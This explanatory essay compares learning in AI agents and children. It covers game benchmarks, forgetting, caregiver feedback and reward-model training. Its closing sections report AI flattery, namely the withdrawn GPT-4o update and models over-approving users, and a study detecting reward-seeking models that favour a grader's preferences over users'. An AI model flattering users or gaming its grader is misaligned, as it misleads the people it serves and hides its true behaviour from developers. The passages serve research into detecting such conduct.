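*Learn2Play Bench* tested stronger models over several rounds. It contains 20 text games with hidden rules, and players get five rounds of each game, or ten for the five hardest. In ten of the games, details such as the characters or the menu change between rounds while the rules stay the same. Scores run from 0 to about 100, where 100 is the best known or estimated result.

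Li and colleagues tested the models as agents, which choose actions, observe the results and choose again. A program called a harness connects the model to the game, carries out its actions and stores its notes. The agents in the table could also write and run code. Between 21 and 30 college students played each game, and they were not allowed to use code or AI.

| Player | Best round | Average round | Gain from early to late rounds |
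|---|---|---|---|
| Best student in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Top five students in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | +17.1 |
| All students | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini in OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise that the best humans reached higher peaks than any agent. However, the "best student" is a different person in each game, chosen afterwards as the highest scorer among more than 20 players. Each agent played each game three times, and its score is the average of the three peaks, so using only the best one would have raised it. Of the 11 models tested in OpenCode, an open-source harness, all but GPT-5 Mini did better than the average student.

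The selection also affects another apparent difference, that the best students had high peaks but lower averages than the best agents. Li and colleagues chose these students by their peaks, and a high peak can include luck that doesn't carry over to other rounds. The best round was 1.6 times the average round among the selected students but 1.4 times among all students, which is close to the leading agents' ratio of 1.3. Li and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that people explore more and so score lower in some rounds.

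Results differed between games. The best students did better than Opus 5.5 at finding new recipes for gems, while Opus 5.5 did better at a multi-step rescue and at predicting the output of a hidden machine. In the machine game, agents wrote programs to work out the rule. The two best students almost stopped testing the machine in the later rounds, perhaps because they were bored or thought they knew enough.

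### From 1 per cent to 100 in nine months

Language models were worse at new games until recently. *AI GAMESTORE* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2026) adapted 100 popular games from the Apple App Store and Steam, and had 106 people play ten of them for two minutes each. The best of seven models released in 2025 typically scored less than a tenth as much as the median player, although the games paused every second to let it think. The models were weakest at games that depended on memory, planning or working out how the game behaved.

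*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set of abstract turn-based games in which players must discover both the rules and the goal. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people had solved all 135 games without instructions when the test came out in March 2026, while every leading model scored below 1 per cent.

The scoring explains part of that gap. If a person needs *h* moves for a level and a model needs *a*, the model's score for the level is

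(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1

At launch, *h* was the number of moves taken by the second-best of ten first-time players. A model that took twice as many moves would get 25 per cent, and one that took ten times as many would get 1 per cent. A very low score could therefore mean the model solved a level but used many more moves than the human. The formula counts only moves, so a model can do any amount of computing between them without lowering its score.

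Scores rose quickly after March. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported a score of 30.2 per cent for Claude Opus 5 in July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Faisal (2026) gives the December results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Reasoning kept between moves |
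|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 0.4% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The last column shows how much these results depend on memory. With the standard harness, a model keeps any notes it chooses to write but loses the rest of its reasoning after each move. The other set-up keeps that reasoning and condenses the older parts when the input gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game where no leading model had got past the first level with the standard harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when it kept its reasoning.

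It isn't obvious which set-up is fairer. One argument for letting models keep their reasoning between moves is that a person who forgot their train of thought after every move would also play badly. The standard harness, however, makes it easier to compare models from different companies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepted general settings available to every customer but not tools built for this particular test.

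GPT-6 Astra wrote the rules it found as short logical statements and invented a shorthand for tracking the game and planning moves. In effect, it built a world model, as EfficientZero does, but in text. A model can correct one wrong rule in text immediately, without the many small weight changes that a network needs.

It is unclear how unfamiliar the ARC-AGI-3 games still are to newer models. Developers have known the format since March and can train models on similar puzzles. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. In a Witness game with common mechanics, the model stated the hidden rules before its first move. In another, which combined rules in a more unusual way, it scored lower than its predecessor. Some of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 may therefore come from practice with similar puzzles, much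 as a person who has played many platform games learns the next one faster.

### Settling on a strategy too early

The agents that failed in *Learn2Play Bench* often stopped looking for a better strategy once they had one that worked fairly well. In one game, players combine ingredients to make increasingly valuable gems. After one failed combination, an agent using Opus 5 wrote a note never to combine third-tier gems. It then kept repeating a plan worth 426 points, when the best possible result was 791.

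Li and colleagues tried to measure this tendency in the games that stay the same from round to round. They scored how similar the actions were in successive rounds, with 1 meaning identical. The average was 0.54 for the top three students and 0.66 for agents. After a round that went worse than the one before, the students set a new personal best in the next round 33 per cent of the time, and the agents did so 22 per cent of the time.

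The evidence for a difference in recovery is weak, since the students' figure comes from 13 successes in 39 cases. The agents in this comparison also used simpler harnesses than the agents that came close to the best students. The evidence for repetition is stronger because Botos and colleagues also found it. After a first win, people usually found a shorter route and needed a median of 32 moves for later wins on the same level. The language models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models replayed the winning route exactly, even when they had already described a shorter one in their reasoning. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly did it.

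Repeating what worked is reasonable for an agent with few rounds left, since a new gem recipe might yield nothing. Repeating becomes a mistake when several rounds remain, because the agent could use any discovery in all the later rounds.

### Describing a strategy and playing it

Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, studied how people and agents improve at strategy in three games with known rules: Four in a Row, a small version of Othello, and a game about trapping a cat by building walls. Each game has a move that tempts beginners but is often bad. In Othello, for example, beginners like to flip as many discs as possible, which can leave them with few good moves later.

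The 32 human players each completed at least 11 games, and most of them moved away from such habits. All 12 who played Four in a Row chose the best column more often at the end than at the beginning, and 10 of the 11 Othello players made better choices in critical positions. Guo and colleagues also tested four designs for agents that learn from experience, over 128 rounds of play. These agents sometimes improved, but the gains didn't last.

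The agents' notes often contained good advice, such as to check for threats or keep several moves open, but the agents then failed to apply it when choosing a move, or miscalculated where a piece would land. In psychologists' terms, they had declarative knowledge of the strategy but had not turned it into procedural knowledge. The human players had much less need to put what they learned into words, because repeated play directly changed how they chose moves.

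This result may not hold for the best current agents, which gained more than the students did in *Learn2Play Bench*. In that benchmark, Opus 5 turned a failure into better play when assigning guests to rooms in a haunted inn. It had written down which guests could not stay where, but it filled the rooms one at a time and left no safe room for the last guest. In the next round, it kept some rooms free for the guests with the fewest options.

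### Learning from notes

Agents in these studies learn between rounds only through what their harness saves. Li and colleagues showed this by removing all records of earlier rounds. Opus 5's score then fell 5 points from the early to the late rounds, and two other models' scores hardly changed. With complete records of earlier rounds in the input, all three models improved by 6 to 17 points.

How to store the lessons is less clear. Kimi K3 did better with complete records than with any of four methods that condense them into advice, rules or routines. A condensed rule can be wrong, and the agent can't notice the error once the original evidence is gone. For instance, one method turned a single failed gem combination into a ban on many combinations the agent had never tried. But complete records are not best for every model. Opus 5 scored highest with the method that produced that ban, and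 GPT-5 Mini scored highest with written reflections. As Faisal describes it, the winner of ARC Prize's 2026 paper competition keeps the complete history and lets the model search it with code.

A model can also record the wrong thing in its notes. In a game about cooking for a king, GPT-5 Mini kept serving the first dish on the menu, although the menu changed between banquets and the king had refused some of the dishes listed first. Opus 5 worked out which features the king liked and chose matching dishes from each new menu. Across all the games that could change between rounds, Opus 5 improved by 3.5 points a round when the details changed and 4.1 when they stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 2.2 and 4.9 points, so more than half its usual progress depended on seeing the same situation again.

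Learning from text takes few attempts but a lot of reading. An agent running Kimi K3 in OpenCode processed an average of 560,000 tokens per round, many of which repeated text already in its input. That is about as much language as a person takes in over two weeks at 2,000 words an hour. A practised human player doesn't have to review every earlier game before making a move.

### Why new learning can erase old

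The obvious alternative is to train the lessons into the model's weights. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, one of Buckman's four contrasts between models and people. It happens because the same weights support many abilities, and a training step without old examples does nothing to protect the old abilities.

McCloskey and Cohen (1989) taught a small network to add one to other numbers, and then to add two. As it learned the new sums, it quickly lost the old ones. A child who learns the two-times table may mix up a few answers at first, but doesn't forget the whole one-times table.

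One remedy is to make important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, added a penalty to the error on the new task:

L(w) = L_new(w) + (λ/2) · Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)²

Here *w_i** is the value of weight *i* after the old task, *F_i* is how much the old task depends on that weight, and *λ* sets the strength of the protection. Weights that mattered little to the old task can still change freely. Constantinescu and colleagues used such a penalty to make language models keep their first language. Its drawback is that the network has less freedom to learn new tasks as more old ones are protected.

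Another remedy is to mix old examples with the new ones. Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) continued the pretraining of language models on new text and found that including as little as 5 per cent old text prevented most of the forgetting when the old and new text were similar. This works well for a developer who has the old data and can run a large training job every few months. It is harder after every conversation or game, when there are few new examples and the model must keep thousands of unrelated abilities.

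Changing fewer weights also reduces forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score on those questions dropped by 89 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 11 per cent when they updated just the small set of memory entries that the new facts used most. The model learned roughly the same number of new facts with both methods.

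How much a model forgets also depends on how it is trained. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning (RL) causes less forgetting than imitating examples, even when both reach the same level on the new task. They attribute this to the fact that RL tends to find solutions close to what the model already does. This fits the result of Xi and colleagues, whose model learned crafting by RL and kept nearly all its skill at shopping.

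Forgetting is therefore a much smaller problem than it was in 1989, but agents still rarely learn by changing their weights as they work. Li and colleagues review 14 methods for learning from experience, and only one, TT-SI (2026), does this. The agent writes training examples based on cases it was unsure about, then fine-tunes on them. Besides forgetting, expense is a reason to avoid this approach. A company can serve millions of users with one set of weights and a separate file of notes for each user, whereas separate weights for each user would be far more expensive to store, run and test.

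Notes also can't damage what a model has already learned, since they don't change its weights. If a bad rule about gems gets into the notes, the model can recover as soon as someone deletes it. However, every lesson has to fit in the input or be found by a search, and practice never makes the model itself better at the game.

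## Do models learn from other people as children do?

Children usually learn with other people, who react to what they do, help with the hard parts and answer questions, whereas an agent that relies on its own notes learns alone. Frank names interaction with caregivers as a possible but unexplored reason why children's word learning speeds up. As late as 2021, *Towards Interactive Language Modeling* noted that interaction played little or no role in training language models, despite its importance in many theories of how children learn to talk.

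### Live speech and recorded speech

Kuhl, Tsao and Liu (2003) gave nine-month-old American babies 12 sessions of 25 minutes with Mandarin speakers, who read to them and played with toys. Afterwards the babies could tell apart two Mandarin consonants about as well as babies growing up in Taiwan. Other babies who got the same material from the same speakers on video, or as sound alone, did no better than babies who had heard only English.

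Five hours of speech from a person was therefore enough, while the same speech from a screen had no measurable effect. But a person in the room can also do things a video can't, such as hold out a toy or wait for the baby to look up. Roseberry, Hirsh-Pasek and Golinkoff (2014) isolated one of these differences by teaching new verbs to two-year-olds over video chat. The children learned the verbs about as well as in person, but did not learn them from a recording of the same adult chatting with another child. This suggests that two-year-olds can learn verbs through a screen when the person on it responds to them.

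The timing of a response matters even before babies can talk. Goldstein, King and West (2003) asked one group of mothers to smile, move closer and touch their babies as soon as they babbled. A second group did the same things on a schedule copied from the first group, so their responses weren't timed to their own babies' babbling. Only the babies whose mothers responded immediately to their babbling began to make more speech-like syllables. Goldstein and Schwade (2008) then varied what the mothers said. When mothers replied right after a babble, babies shifted their babbling towards the sound pattern they heard, whether that was plain vowels or a consonant followed by a vowel.

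A smile is close to what Turing meant by a reward signal. A spoken reply also gives the baby sounds to aim for, which makes it the extra channel of communication he thought a pupil would need.

### Attention and help

Much of what a child learns from people depends on joint attention, in which two people attend to the same thing and each knows that the other is doing so. In Baldwin (1991), an experimenter waited until a child was looking at one toy, then looked at another and named it. By about 18 months, children checked where the speaker was looking and did not attach the word to the toy they had been looking at themselves. A model that matches words to whatever a camera on the child's head shows would attach the word to the wrong toy. Adults can also follow the child's attention. Tomasello and Farrar (1986) found that children learned a word more easily if the adult named something the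 child was already attending to.

Adults also help with tasks that a child can't yet manage alone. The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky called the range of such tasks the zone of proximal development. In his example, two children working alone solve problems at the level of an eight-year-old. With some help, one reaches the level of a twelve-year-old and the other that of a nine-year-old. Vygotsky thought that teaching should aim at this range, and that a test taken alone doesn't measure it.

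Parents may not need to adjust everything they say to achieve this. They don't usually match their speech closely to a child's level, but Bala, Heim and colleagues found in *Pragmatic Modelling in Language Learning* that caregivers' feedback on questions and answers changed in frequency and complexity as children developed. A parent may talk in much the same way to a two-year-old and a three-year-old but respond differently to what each says.

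### Do parents correct grammar?

Psychologists have argued for over 50 years about whether children find out which of their sentences are ungrammatical. The question matters because an overly broad rule is hard to give up without this information. A child who thinks "giggle" works like "tickle" may say "Don't giggle me", and other people's correct sentences will not directly contradict that belief.

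Brown and Hanlon (1970) studied transcripts of three children and found that their parents' approval depended on whether a sentence was true, and hardly at all on its grammar. When one girl said of her mother, "he a girl", the mother answered, "That's right". Another parent objected to a grammatical sentence because the child had called a lighthouse a farmhouse.

Later researchers looked for subtler signals. Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues (1984) found that mothers of two-year-olds repeated about 20 per cent of their children's ungrammatical sentences and 12 per cent of their grammatical ones. Marcus (1993) replied that this signal was too noisy to be much use. He calculated that a child would have to say the same sentence more than 85 times to tell from the responses that it was wrong. But his calculation treats each sentence separately, and a child who could pool the reactions to many sentences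 with the same mistake would need to repeat each one far less.

Chouinard and Clark (2003) described a more informative response. When a child says "I falled", a parent may ask, "You fell?" The parent changes the form but keeps the meaning, so the child can see which part was wrong. In recordings of five children learning English or French, parents reformulated incorrect sentences more often than they repeated correct ones. The children often took up the new form, and sometimes objected when the parent had misunderstood them.

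*Communicative Feedback in Response to Children's Grammatical Errors*, a large study of transcripts, adds that caregivers are more likely to acknowledge a sentence if it is grammatical and to ask for clarification if it isn't. There is now good evidence that parents' responses contain usable information about grammar, but it is harder to show that children need it. *Modeling Children's Grammar Learning via Caregiver Feedback in Natural Conversations* explains that a proper test would have to control the feedback on a child's errors separately from everything else the child hears. Researchers can run such a test on a model but not on a child.

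### What a model gets from conversation

The most useful responses in these studies come quickly, fit what the child has just done, and show what the other person means or is paying attention to. Children can also ask questions when they want more. Chouinard (2007) found that four young children asked adults an average of 76 questions an hour to get information.

Pretraining gives immediate feedback on every prediction, so in that sense a model gets trillions of corrections. But the text stays the same whatever the model predicts. Training uses teacher forcing, so after a wrong prediction the model continues from the correct token instead of its own. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with children, who learn from whether other people understand them. A model processes many conversations during pretraining, but nobody responds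 to a sentence it has produced.

Adding more conversation to the training text doesn't solve this. In the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), Poh, Tombolini and Barak describe inserting artificial questions like those parents ask into other kinds of training text. Their models did better on measures related to questions but worse overall, because the new text had less varied grammar.

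A released model does have a conversation partner. If a user says an answer missed the point, the model can ask what they wanted and use the reply. However, its weights usually stay fixed, so the correction has no lasting effect on the model. Developers also train models on human ratings, but a rating carries much less information than a reformulation.

### A teacher for small models

In 2025 the BabyLM competition added an interaction track, in which a larger model could act as a teacher. The teacher could write text for the student model, correct what the student wrote, or score it, but entrants could not give the student the teacher's weights or probabilities. The student could receive at most 100 million words, including the teacher's, and write at most 100 million more.

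Charpentier and colleagues provided a baseline for entrants to beat. A GPT-2 student completed passages from the corpus, and a teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, revised them for grammar, coherence and relevance. The student then trained on the revised passages and learned to prefer the teacher's versions to its own. The winning entry, *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025), used the same teacher and the same kind of student, but the teacher only scored the student's stories.

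| Model and training | Language tasks | Likeness to people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, text only | 55.4 | 17.1 | 36.2 |
| GPT-2, with a teacher's corrections | 54.1 | 20.4 | 37.3 |
| GPT-2, with scores for stories | 54.4 | 20.8 | 37.6 |
| GPT-BERT, best text-only version | 62.7 | 24.2 | 43.5 |

Both forms of teaching slightly lowered GPT-2's score on language tasks and made it more humanlike. Neither helped nearly as much as switching to GPT-BERT, a better design trained without a teacher. Choshen and colleagues report that the track attracted few entries and that none beat the entries in the text-only track.

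The feedback had a clearer effect on storytelling itself. The student always started from the same opening, set in a faraway land, and wrote 331,200 stories. The teacher gave each story 0 to 3 points for readability, coherence and creativity. Leaving aside a term that kept the student close to its pretrained state, the reward was

R = (s/9 + 0.4 × L/100) / 1.4

Here *s* is the total number of points and *L* is the length of the story in tokens, up to 100. After this training, a student pretrained on 90 million words scored higher than one pretrained on 500 million words that had received no feedback. Mayer Martins and colleagues count the feedback stage as 1 million words of input, so on this measure it replaced 410 million words of pretraining.

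That comparison favours feedback. The same teacher supplied the rewards and judged the improvement, and the student wrote about 20 million words of its own during training. The alternative was training on more text from a general corpus, so the experiment doesn't show how much the student would have improved by training on a million words of good stories. Outside storytelling, the most heavily pretrained student got better at keeping track of objects, from 30.3 to 33.1 per cent, while its grammar barely changed.

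### Feedback or extra text?

A teacher usually gives the student extra text as well as feedback. Ma, Wang and Chai (2024), in *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch*, separated the two more carefully. Their student received the first five tokens of a sentence and completed it, and a fully trained model of the same size completed the same sentence as a demonstration. Another model estimated how many steps of ordinary training it usually takes to produce text of that quality. The reward was

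r = log(n̂/n)

where *n̂* is that estimate and *n* is the number of steps the student has actually had. Text that is advanced for the student's "age" therefore earns a positive reward, and the same text earns less later on.

One of these interactive steps followed every three steps of ordinary training. The table shows roughly how long the student took to get halfway to its best performance on common words from the BabyLM corpus.

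| Added to ordinary training | Training steps |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 870 |
| The student's own attempts, with rewards | 790 |
| The teacher's demonstrations, with rewards | 400 |
| Both | 125 |

Some of the gain came from the teacher's text. When Ma and colleagues kept 40 words out of the demonstrations, the student learned those words more slowly. Adding the student's own attempts to the demonstrations made learning about three times faster again, even though these attempts contained no new text from the teacher. Practice seemed to help most with verbs and function words. Students trained in the ordinary way eventually learned just as many words, but took longer.

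In *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, Padovani, Bunzeck and colleagues (2025) found that the kind of text used in further training can matter more than the amount. They trained a model on 10 million words of short exchanges between children and caregivers, then tested whether it could tell a child's real reply from a random one. It was right 64 per cent of the time. Further training to prefer real replies raised this to 68 per cent, but the same amount of training with replies written by a larger model raised it to only 65 per cent.

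But the training exercise was almost the same as the test, and grammar scores did not improve. Padovani and colleagues also tried four less direct rewards, such as a score for how closely the model's reply resembled a larger model's. All four made the model slightly worse at recognising real replies.

### Teaching at the right level

Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, applied Vygotsky's idea to conversation. Small models were very poor at conversation without help. One, when asked what it liked to do in summer, replied with a question about what the matter was. The teacher rewrote the small model's replies, and the model learned to prefer the rewritten versions. Its conversation became more cohesive, but human judges still found most of its replies inappropriate or incoherent.

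In a second experiment, the teacher's language became harder each round, following the levels used for foreign-language learners. This helped little, and reversing the order barely changed grammar scores. The experiment was a weak test of Vygotsky's theory, though, because the difficulty followed a fixed schedule, as it does when researchers sort training text from easy to hard.

Models also seem to need some language before feedback helps them. In Mayer Martins and colleagues' experiment, a student model pretrained on 20 million words mostly learned from feedback to write longer stories, and feedback became useful only somewhere between 20 and 50 million words of pretraining. Babies, however, respond to feedback on their babbling before they say their first word. Part of the difference may lie in the task, since judging a story is far more demanding than smiling at a syllable.

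### Rewarding a model for being understood

Children have a practical reason to speak clearly, because people who understand them can give them what they want. Stöpler and colleagues designed a game that gave a model a similar reason. A speaker model summarised a passage, and a listener model had to answer a question about the passage using only the summary. The speaker's reward rose with how well the answer matched the correct one, and fell if the summary was long or hard to predict.

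The reward did contain some information about grammar, since scrambling the words made the listener's answers worse. But removing common function words such as "the" and "of" did little harm. With a strong penalty for length, the speaker began to drop such words, as young children do. Children may do this because long sentences are hard to produce, while the model was responding to the penalty. The speaker's grammar did not improve in any version of the game. When Stöpler and colleagues used a speaker they had trained from scratch on a small amount of text, its rewards never rose and its output turned into nonsense.

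### Rewards based on real parents

The teacher in most of these experiments is another language model. Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026), in *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning*, used feedback closer to that of real parents. They trained reward models on recorded conversations to predict how a caregiver would respond to a child's sentence. They then used each kind of response as the reward for small GPT-2 models that had learned from speech to children. The table shows the estimated change, in percentage points, in the share of the models' own sentences that were grammatical.

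| Response that determined the reward | After 1 million words of pretraining | After 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver reuses the child's sentence pattern | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| Caregiver asks for clarification (a bad sign) | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| Caregiver says "okay" or "yeah" | +1.7 | +1.7 |
| Caregiver responds with positive emotion | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| Caregiver stays on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

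The effect of "okay" and "yeah" was too small to be reliable. The other responses pushed the models in different directions under the same training procedure, so extra training alone can't explain the results. Reusing a child's pattern probably worked best because adults naturally repeat well-formed phrases more often than badly formed ones. A parent can therefore give useful feedback without meaning to teach anything.

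Rewarding the model when a parent's reply stays on topic may have made its sentences less grammatical, because parents reformulate children's mistakes, as Chouinard and Clark described. A parent who answers "I falled" with "You fell?" is staying on topic, so the model gets a high reward for the mistake. Unlike a child, the model doesn't hear the correct form and gets only a number, which is an example of Turing's worry about rewards.

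None of the caregiver rewards consistently improved scores on BLiMP or on Zorro, a similar test that uses words from speech to children. An artificial reward that directly penalised grammatical errors did improve them, so the training method can work when the signal is clear enough. The tests may also not measure what parents' feedback teaches. According to Fourtassi (2026), at least 40 per cent of children's grammatical errors involve leaving out a required element, but these tests concentrate on other kinds of error.

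### Learning by overhearing

Children learn from other people's conversations, as well as from people who talk to them. Akhtar, Jipson and Callanan (2001) found that children aged about two and a half learned new words just as well by overhearing two adults as by being taught directly. Pretraining is therefore not necessarily missing something essential just because its text isn't addressed to the model.

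The amount of speech addressed to children also varies widely between cultures. Cristia and colleagues (2019) observed Tsimane families, who farm and forage in lowland Bolivia, and estimated that people spent less than a minute per daylight hour talking to each child under four. Casillas, Brown and Levinson (2020) recorded ten young children in a Tseltal Mayan village in Mexico and found that they heard under four minutes an hour of speech addressed to them. The Tseltal children still babbled, said their first words and began to combine words at about the usual ages.

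These milestones are coarse, and directed speech may still help with vocabulary. Weisleder and Fernald (2013) studied 29 Spanish-speaking families in the United States. Children who heard more speech addressed to them at 19 months knew more words at 24 months, while the amount they overheard did not predict vocabulary. Other differences between the families could explain this correlation. Directed speech may also be unusually valuable minute for minute. In the Tseltal village it came in bursts, reaching nearly four times the average rate at the busiest moments.

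Unlike a model in pretraining, a child who overhears a conversation can see what the speakers are looking at and ask about it afterwards. But if Tseltal children learn to talk with only a few minutes an hour of speech directed at them, the lack of a conversation partner probably doesn't explain by itself why a model uses tens of thousands of times more words than a child.

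## What does a learner pick up from being graded?

Ratings are less informative than a parent's replies, but developers rely on them because people can recognise a tactful or helpful answer more easily than they can write a program that checks for one.

### From ratings to a reward

The usual method starts with comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. Christiano and colleagues (2017) taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 such choices, which took one person less than an hour.

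Nobody can compare every answer a model might give, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict the choices. It reads an answer and outputs a score, *r*. The formula assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is predicted to choose each with a probability of 50 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible.

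Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally accurate, but A begins by praising the user's question, and 60 out of 100 raters prefer it. The best fit then scores A higher than B by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, because 1/(1 + e^(−0.41)) is about 0.6.

Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher. The reward model is only reliable for answers like those people have compared, so developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training tries to maximise the average of

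r − β ln(p/p₀)

Here *p* is the probability the model now gives an answer, *p₀* is its probability before training, and *β* is the strength of the penalty. If the original model wrote A and B equally often, the ideal solution's odds of writing A rather than B are the raters' odds, 60/40, raised to the power 1/*β*. The model then compliments the user 60 per cent of the time when *β* is 1, and 98 per cent of the time when *β* is 0.1. Real training usually stops before it reaches the ideal solution, but it moves toward it, so a mild preference among raters can become something the model does almost every time.

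### One score for thousands of steps

In mathematics and coding, a program can check the answer, so training doesn't need a reward model. In a common version of this training, the model might attempt a problem eight times and get it right twice. The average score is 0.25, so each correct attempt is 0.75 above average and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Training makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If 3,000 of the 10,000 tokens in a correct attempt went to a dead end, each of those tokens gets as much credit as each token in the step that solved the problem.

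This partly averages out, because dead ends are more common in attempts that fail. But the averaging takes many attempts, since a pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. Sutskever told Patel that a model trained this way learns nothing from a long task until it has proposed a solution.

People seldom have to wait that long. Sutskever's example is a chess player who loses a piece and knows at once that something went wrong. In reinforcement learning, an estimate of this kind is called a value function. It gives the final score to expect from the current situation, *s*:

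V(s) = average final score when continuing from s

Each step can then receive credit equal to the change in *V*. If a bad idea cuts the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.2, that step gets −0.4 immediately. Over a whole attempt, these changes add up to the final score minus the first estimate. A good value function assigns more of the credit or blame to the steps that made the difference, without adding any reward.

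EfficientZero used a value function, which estimates how promising a position is. Such estimates are harder to make for language models, because a model may follow a wrong idea, go back and still succeed. Patel recalled that the Chinese company DeepSeek had mentioned this difficulty when it described its reasoning model R1. Sutskever expects researchers to overcome it. He also thinks a model without a value function could learn anything that a model with one could, only more slowly. On that view, the lack of a good value function may partly explain why models need so much practice, but it doesn't explain why they generalise worse than people.

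### Do emotions work as a value function?

There is good evidence that brains compute something like the change in *V*. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997) reviewed recordings from dopamine-releasing cells in monkeys. The cells fired when the animal got juice it hadn't expected. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead. If no juice followed, their firing dropped at the moment it was due.

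Sutskever suggested that human emotions adjust the value function in ways that evolution fixed in advance. He thinks that because emotions are simple, they are useful in many situations, including ones our ancestors never faced, though not in all. Hunger, for instance, is a poor guide when food is plentiful.

Sutskever's evidence was the case of a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man still spoke well and solved puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever told the story from memory, didn't name the patient and wasn't sure whether a stroke or an accident had caused the damage.

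The story closely resembles the well-documented case of EVR, an accountant who had lost part of his frontal lobes in an operation to remove a tumour (Eslinger and Damasio, 1985). He did very well on intelligence tests, but he went bankrupt after a bad business venture and could spend hours deciding where to eat. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Antonio Damasio described a very similar patient, whom he called Elliot, and linked his poor decisions to a lack of feeling.

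That explanation is less certain than the facts of the case. Bechara and colleagues (1994) tested patients with similar damage on a card game in which two decks offer big wins but lose money in the long run. Healthy players learned to avoid those decks, but the patients didn't, as if they lacked a feeling that warned them off. However, the bad decks start with several wins, so players first learn to like them and then have to change their minds. When Fellows and Farah (2005) rearranged the cards so that the losses came early, patients with this damage did as well as healthy people. Their difficulty may therefore lie in revising a first impression rather than in sensing how things are going.

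### Learning to flatter

Training tends to make any behavior that raises the score more common, whether or not the developers want it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then withdrew it within days because it praised users too lavishly and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. Before the release, some of its expert testers thought the new version seemed slightly off, but the users who tried it liked it. In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth also attributes models' excessive agreeableness to training on human approval.

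The problem extended beyond one update. Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models descriptions of people's actions and found that the models approved of them about 50 per cent more often than human respondents did. In the same study, people who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to make amends, yet they rated its answers as better. Training on such ratings will therefore reinforce flattery unless another part of the reward penalises it. But in August 2025 OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had cut flattering replies from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them.

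Children learn to flatter too. Fu and Lee (2007) asked children aged three to six to rate a drawing, sometimes with the artist in the room. Three-year-olds gave about the same rating either way, but many five- and six-year-olds gave a higher one when the artist was there. Nobody had set out to reward them for flattery, but they had probably noticed how people react to criticism, and by that age they could also tell when criticism would matter.

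### Working for the grader

A model that knows it is being graded might try to work out what the grader will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Earlier researchers saw a simpler version of the problem when they rewarded a program for reaching a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a game level, and the program learned to run to the right.

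Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two possibilities by changing what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy then writes code in the style it associates with the grader, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'. The researchers used documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leaders, and on short coding tasks it identified the right group each time.

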